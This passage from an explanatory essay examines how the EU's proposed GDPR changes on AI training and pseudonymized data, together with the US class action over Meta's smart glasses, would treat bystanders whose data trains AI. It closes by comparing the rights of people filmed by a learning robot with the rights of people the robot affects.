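The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It wanted to state explicitly when companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and use AI. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, the Commission's version included an unconditional right to object and more transparency.

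The governments' compromise text from May 2026 deleted this proposal, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But their negotiating position, which the Irish presidency announced on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), includes a new version called Article 88bis.

People disagree about how much this article would change. *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, explains that many companies already train AI on the basis of legitimate interest, although the legality of doing so is disputed, and that the article would settle the dispute in their favor. On this reading, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people in the data. *AI*, a statement that the privacy campaign group noyb published two days after the agreement, argues that companies' interests would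 automatically be assumed to prevail. It adds that the article would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and data that they entered decades ago.

KIberblick's reading seems more faithful to the article as both describe it, since the article relies on the existing legal basis, which includes weighing interests. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also reports that the existing basis would remain, including the right to object. But noyb may prove right in practice, because a company that can point to an article permitting AI training will probably spend less time on the interests of strangers, and a regulator may be slower to challenge it.

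The right to object also looks weaker in the governments' text than in the Commission's. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right, which would have let bystanders opt out without having to argue their case. The governments' text refers instead to the existing right, which a company can override if it has compelling grounds. noyb argues that this reference adds nothing, because the right would apply anyway. KIberblick reads it as covering AI processing on every legal basis, which would be a modest extension but would still let companies override objections.

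The governments would allow a narrow exception for sensitive data that ends up in training data incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

Another proposed article, on pseudonymized data, could matter more for people whom sensors record. In such data, a code replaces a person's name. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the governments kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. But KIberblick explains that the new article restores some of that change. Under it, pseudonymized data would not count as personal for a company that can't identify the people behind the codes.

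If the university sold its numbered tracks to a robot company that had no way to connect them to students, the university would still have to follow the GDPR, but the tracks would not be personal data for the company. The company could learn a reward from them without informing the students, who would have no right to object. If it passed the tracks to somebody who could identify the students, the GDPR would apply again.

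None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the governments and the Commission. The final text could differ from all the versions so far.

### Meta's smart glasses

These questions have already come up in a dispute in the United States over Meta's smart glasses. The glasses have cameras and microphones, and the wearer can ask Meta's AI about whatever is in view. A small light comes on when the camera records.

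In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* published an investigation based partly on interviews with workers at Sama, a Kenyan company that labeled data for Meta. According to the summary in *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026), the workers described reviewing footage of people changing clothes, using bathrooms and having intimate encounters. Some recordings also showed financial information. Kenya opened an inquiry of its own.

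In March, customers sued Meta in a federal court in California. They alleged that Meta had advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors who could watch and label them for AI development. The complaint, which relied on the Swedish reports, also alleged that some workers saw identifiable faces despite Meta's measures to hide them.

These claims concerned promises Meta had made to its customers. On August 31, the lawyers filed an amended complaint that added people who had never bought or worn the glasses but whom wearers had recorded without their knowledge. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that dozens of consumers had joined the case by then.

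The amended complaint distinguishes agreeing to be recorded from agreeing to what happens afterwards. It argues that even a bystander who notices the glasses and doesn't mind them "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data", because Meta never told bystanders about it. This argument is strong because the light on the glasses can show a stranger that the camera is on, but not that a worker in another country might watch the recording or that a company might train AI on it.

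Meta told Hong that it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them. It said that, like many other companies, it may review data from people who use Meta AI to improve its products, and that it filters the data to help remove identifying information. Meta explained what its users can expect, but said much less about why the same terms should apply to someone who sat opposite a user on a train.

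The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* describes the most recent step, a consolidated suit in which the lawyers have proposed a class of people recorded without their knowledge. A judge would still have to approve that class before the case could proceed on behalf of everyone in it.

The class action over Meta's smart glasses depends on US law, which has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Sellers (2026), in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*, describes a complaint that combines wiretap claims with the argument that the product is defective. Neither wiretap law nor product liability law was designed for bystanders whose behavior shapes a learned reward. Wiretap laws mainly protect conversations, so they may protect a bystander whose voice the glasses picked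 up more than one who walked past in silence.

In the EU, a wearer who filmed only at home for her own use might fall under the household exemption, but Meta would not. Meta would need a legal basis for training on the footage, and bystanders' expectations would count heavily against the company, especially for recordings made in a bathroom.

The allegations concern AI training in general. No source shows that Meta used the footage to learn a reward, and labeled video has many other uses, such as teaching a model to recognize objects. The case is still relevant because the privacy questions would be much the same if it had. Under the law, they depend mainly on how a company got the data and what it told people, and little on what the resulting model does.

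### Protection without a say

Of the three positions on bystanders, the GDPR is closest to protecting them without taking direction from them. It limits what companies may do with a person's data and gives her some ways to enforce those limits. It doesn't require companies to count her preferences, or to leave her out if she hasn't agreed, since legitimate interest lets them use data without consent. The silent-party guidance is the clearest example, because it lets a company handle a stranger's data to serve its customer and forbids nearly every other use of it.

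But the GDPR protects people from misuse of their data, while the third position would protect them from whatever the system does.

| Person | GDPR rights over the learning | Affected by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Student whom the camera filmed | yes, if someone could identify her | yes |
| Tourist who walked past once and flew home | yes, if someone could identify her | no |
| Groundskeeper, never filmed | no | yes |

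The tourist could object under data-protection law to the university's use of her walk, even though the robot will never affect her. The groundskeeper can't use that law to keep the robot off wet grass, because the university learned nothing from him. Other laws may help him if the robot injures him or breaks his tools.

The student can do more than he can, but only about her own data. If her objection succeeds, the university must stop using her walk. The robot can still cross the lawn if the other 99 walks favor it, and she has no right to argue that it shouldn't.

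Before an organization starts a project that poses a high risk to people's rights, the GDPR requires it to assess the project's impact and, where appropriate, to ask the people concerned or their representatives for their views. The university might therefore have to consult students before it filmed them, but it would only have to ask about the filming, not about where the robot should go.
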